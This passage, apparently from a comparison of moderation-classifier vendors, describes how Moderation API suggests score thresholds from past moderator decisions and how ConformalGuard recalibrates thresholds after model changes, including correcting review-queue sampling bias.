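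Moderation API, another vendor, suggests thresholds by comparing the scores of items that moderators allowed and rejected in the past. Customers can preview the effect of a new threshold before applying it. The suggestions are most useful after a few hundred decisions. But a review queue usually contains only texts that an earlier rule flagged, so it provides little evidence about harmful texts that scored too low to enter it, and its benign texts are harder to classify than average. A customer can correct for this by adding a random sample of texts that never reached the queue.

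*ConformalGuard* has the strictest rule for updates. After any change to the model or its instructions, the operator should freeze the new version, score a fresh set of legitimate texts and recompute the threshold before using it. An older labelled sample is still worth keeping. If the texts and the operator's policy haven't changed, the operator can rescore it with the new model and reset the threshold without paying for new labels. Regular rescoring also reveals unannounced vendor upgrades, because large changes in the scores of identical texts point to a change in the model or its settings.
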